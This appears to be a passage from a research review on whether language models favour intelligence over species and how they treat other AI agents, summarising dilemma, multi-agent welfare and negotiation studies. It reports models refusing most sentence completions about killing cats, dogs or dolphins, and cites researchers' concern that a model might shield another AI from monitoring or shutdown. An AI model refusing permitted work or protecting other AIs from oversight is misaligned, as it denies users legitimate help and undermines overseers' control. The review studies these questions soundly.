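The most direct evidence on whether models favour intelligence comes from an experiment on saving lives in *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked seven models to choose which of two dying individuals should get the only available medicine. Each individual was a human or a chimpanzee, with either high or low cognitive capacity. The researchers told the models when the two had identical cognitive capacities, and both always had the same capacity to suffer. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, and each answered every question 50 times. An earlier study had put the same dilemmas to 296 Americans.

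| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee of equal capacity | Favoured the human | All seven had no preference |
| Less capable human and more capable chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Five favoured the chimpanzee and two had no preference |
| More capable human and less capable chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Six favoured the human |
| Two of the same species with unequal capacities | Slightly favoured the more capable one | Nearly all strongly favoured the more capable one |

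Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick showed no preference in the second row. Otherwise, the models mostly chose by intelligence rather than species. This would be worrying in a system that had to choose between people and a more capable AI. Nobody tested that choice, so we don't know whether the models would make it the same way.

The models may also have thought that a more capable being had more to lose by dying. The results can't rule this out, because no dilemma gave the less capable individual clearly more at stake. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that the question drew attention to cognitive capacity. Models might have favoured an obviously irrelevant trait if the question had emphasised that instead. All seven models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

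In another set of dilemmas, the same models nearly always saved one human over dogs or pigs, even when there were 100 animals. They favored humans more strongly than human adults or children did. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models assumed humans were more intelligent.

Some models also repeated human inconsistencies about animals. The researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. On average, the models complied with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. If models learn their concern for animals from people, they may also learn these inconsistencies.

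### How models treat other AIs

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) observed what models do for one another when nobody has asked them to help. They put Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings. In one, a model had queued enough computing jobs to fill a shared server until its deadline. Another agent then arrived and could not work unless the first gave up some of its places in the queue. In other settings, a model supervised an agent that was receiving hostile comments, read messages from an agent struggling with a proof, or designed an experiment that might be unpleasant for the AI it studied.

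Claude showed the most regard for other AIs on average and GPT-5.5 the least, but the order varied a lot. Grok was the most willing to give up places in the queue but almost never comforted anyone. Responsibility also seemed to matter. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT offered comfort or support in 43% of cases when they supervised the other agent, but in only 14% when the two were equals.

The study also found, in a closer look at Claude, that it showed more regard for another agent when helping took less away from its own task, when the other agent expressed more distress, and when that agent had more parameters. Parameter count is only a rough guide to capability, but a capability-neutral objective should not produce more regard for larger models unless they also have more at stake. The sensitivity to distress is more encouraging, because it doesn't depend on what the other agent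 can offer.

Labels also affected how models treated other agents. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Within a single setting, one model's regard could vary by as much as 75 percentage points depending on the recipient. ozb's random traits were supposed to discourage this kind of discrimination. But a family name may be useful information, for example about whether the other agent is likely to reason the same way, so random traits alone might not remove the bias.

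Cassel and colleagues say they measured only apparent regard. A model that gives computing time to an agent with nothing to offer may care about that agent, or may expect sharing to serve some larger goal. The researchers also worry that too much regard between AIs could be dangerous, since a model might protect another from monitoring or shutdown. Concern for weaker AIs and concern for people could then require different actions. All three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

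Bargaining gives a strong model a more obvious opportunity to take advantage of a weak one. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate as buyers and sellers, and some got significantly better deals for their users than others. Users with weaker models may therefore lose money even if nobody intends to exploit them. This doesn't show that the stronger models lack concern for the other side, because a model acting for a client is supposed to get a good price.

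Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that models also differ in how much they respond to incentives in standard economic games. GPT-4o cooperated more than people typically do and reacted little when the payoffs changed, while o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, came closer to maximising its own payoff. A model with GPT-4o's habit might keep cooperating after it learns that a partner can't reciprocate, though the same insensitivity to payoffs could make it easy to exploit. If reasoning tends to replace such habits with calculation, more capable agents may be the first to notice when helping no longer benefits them.
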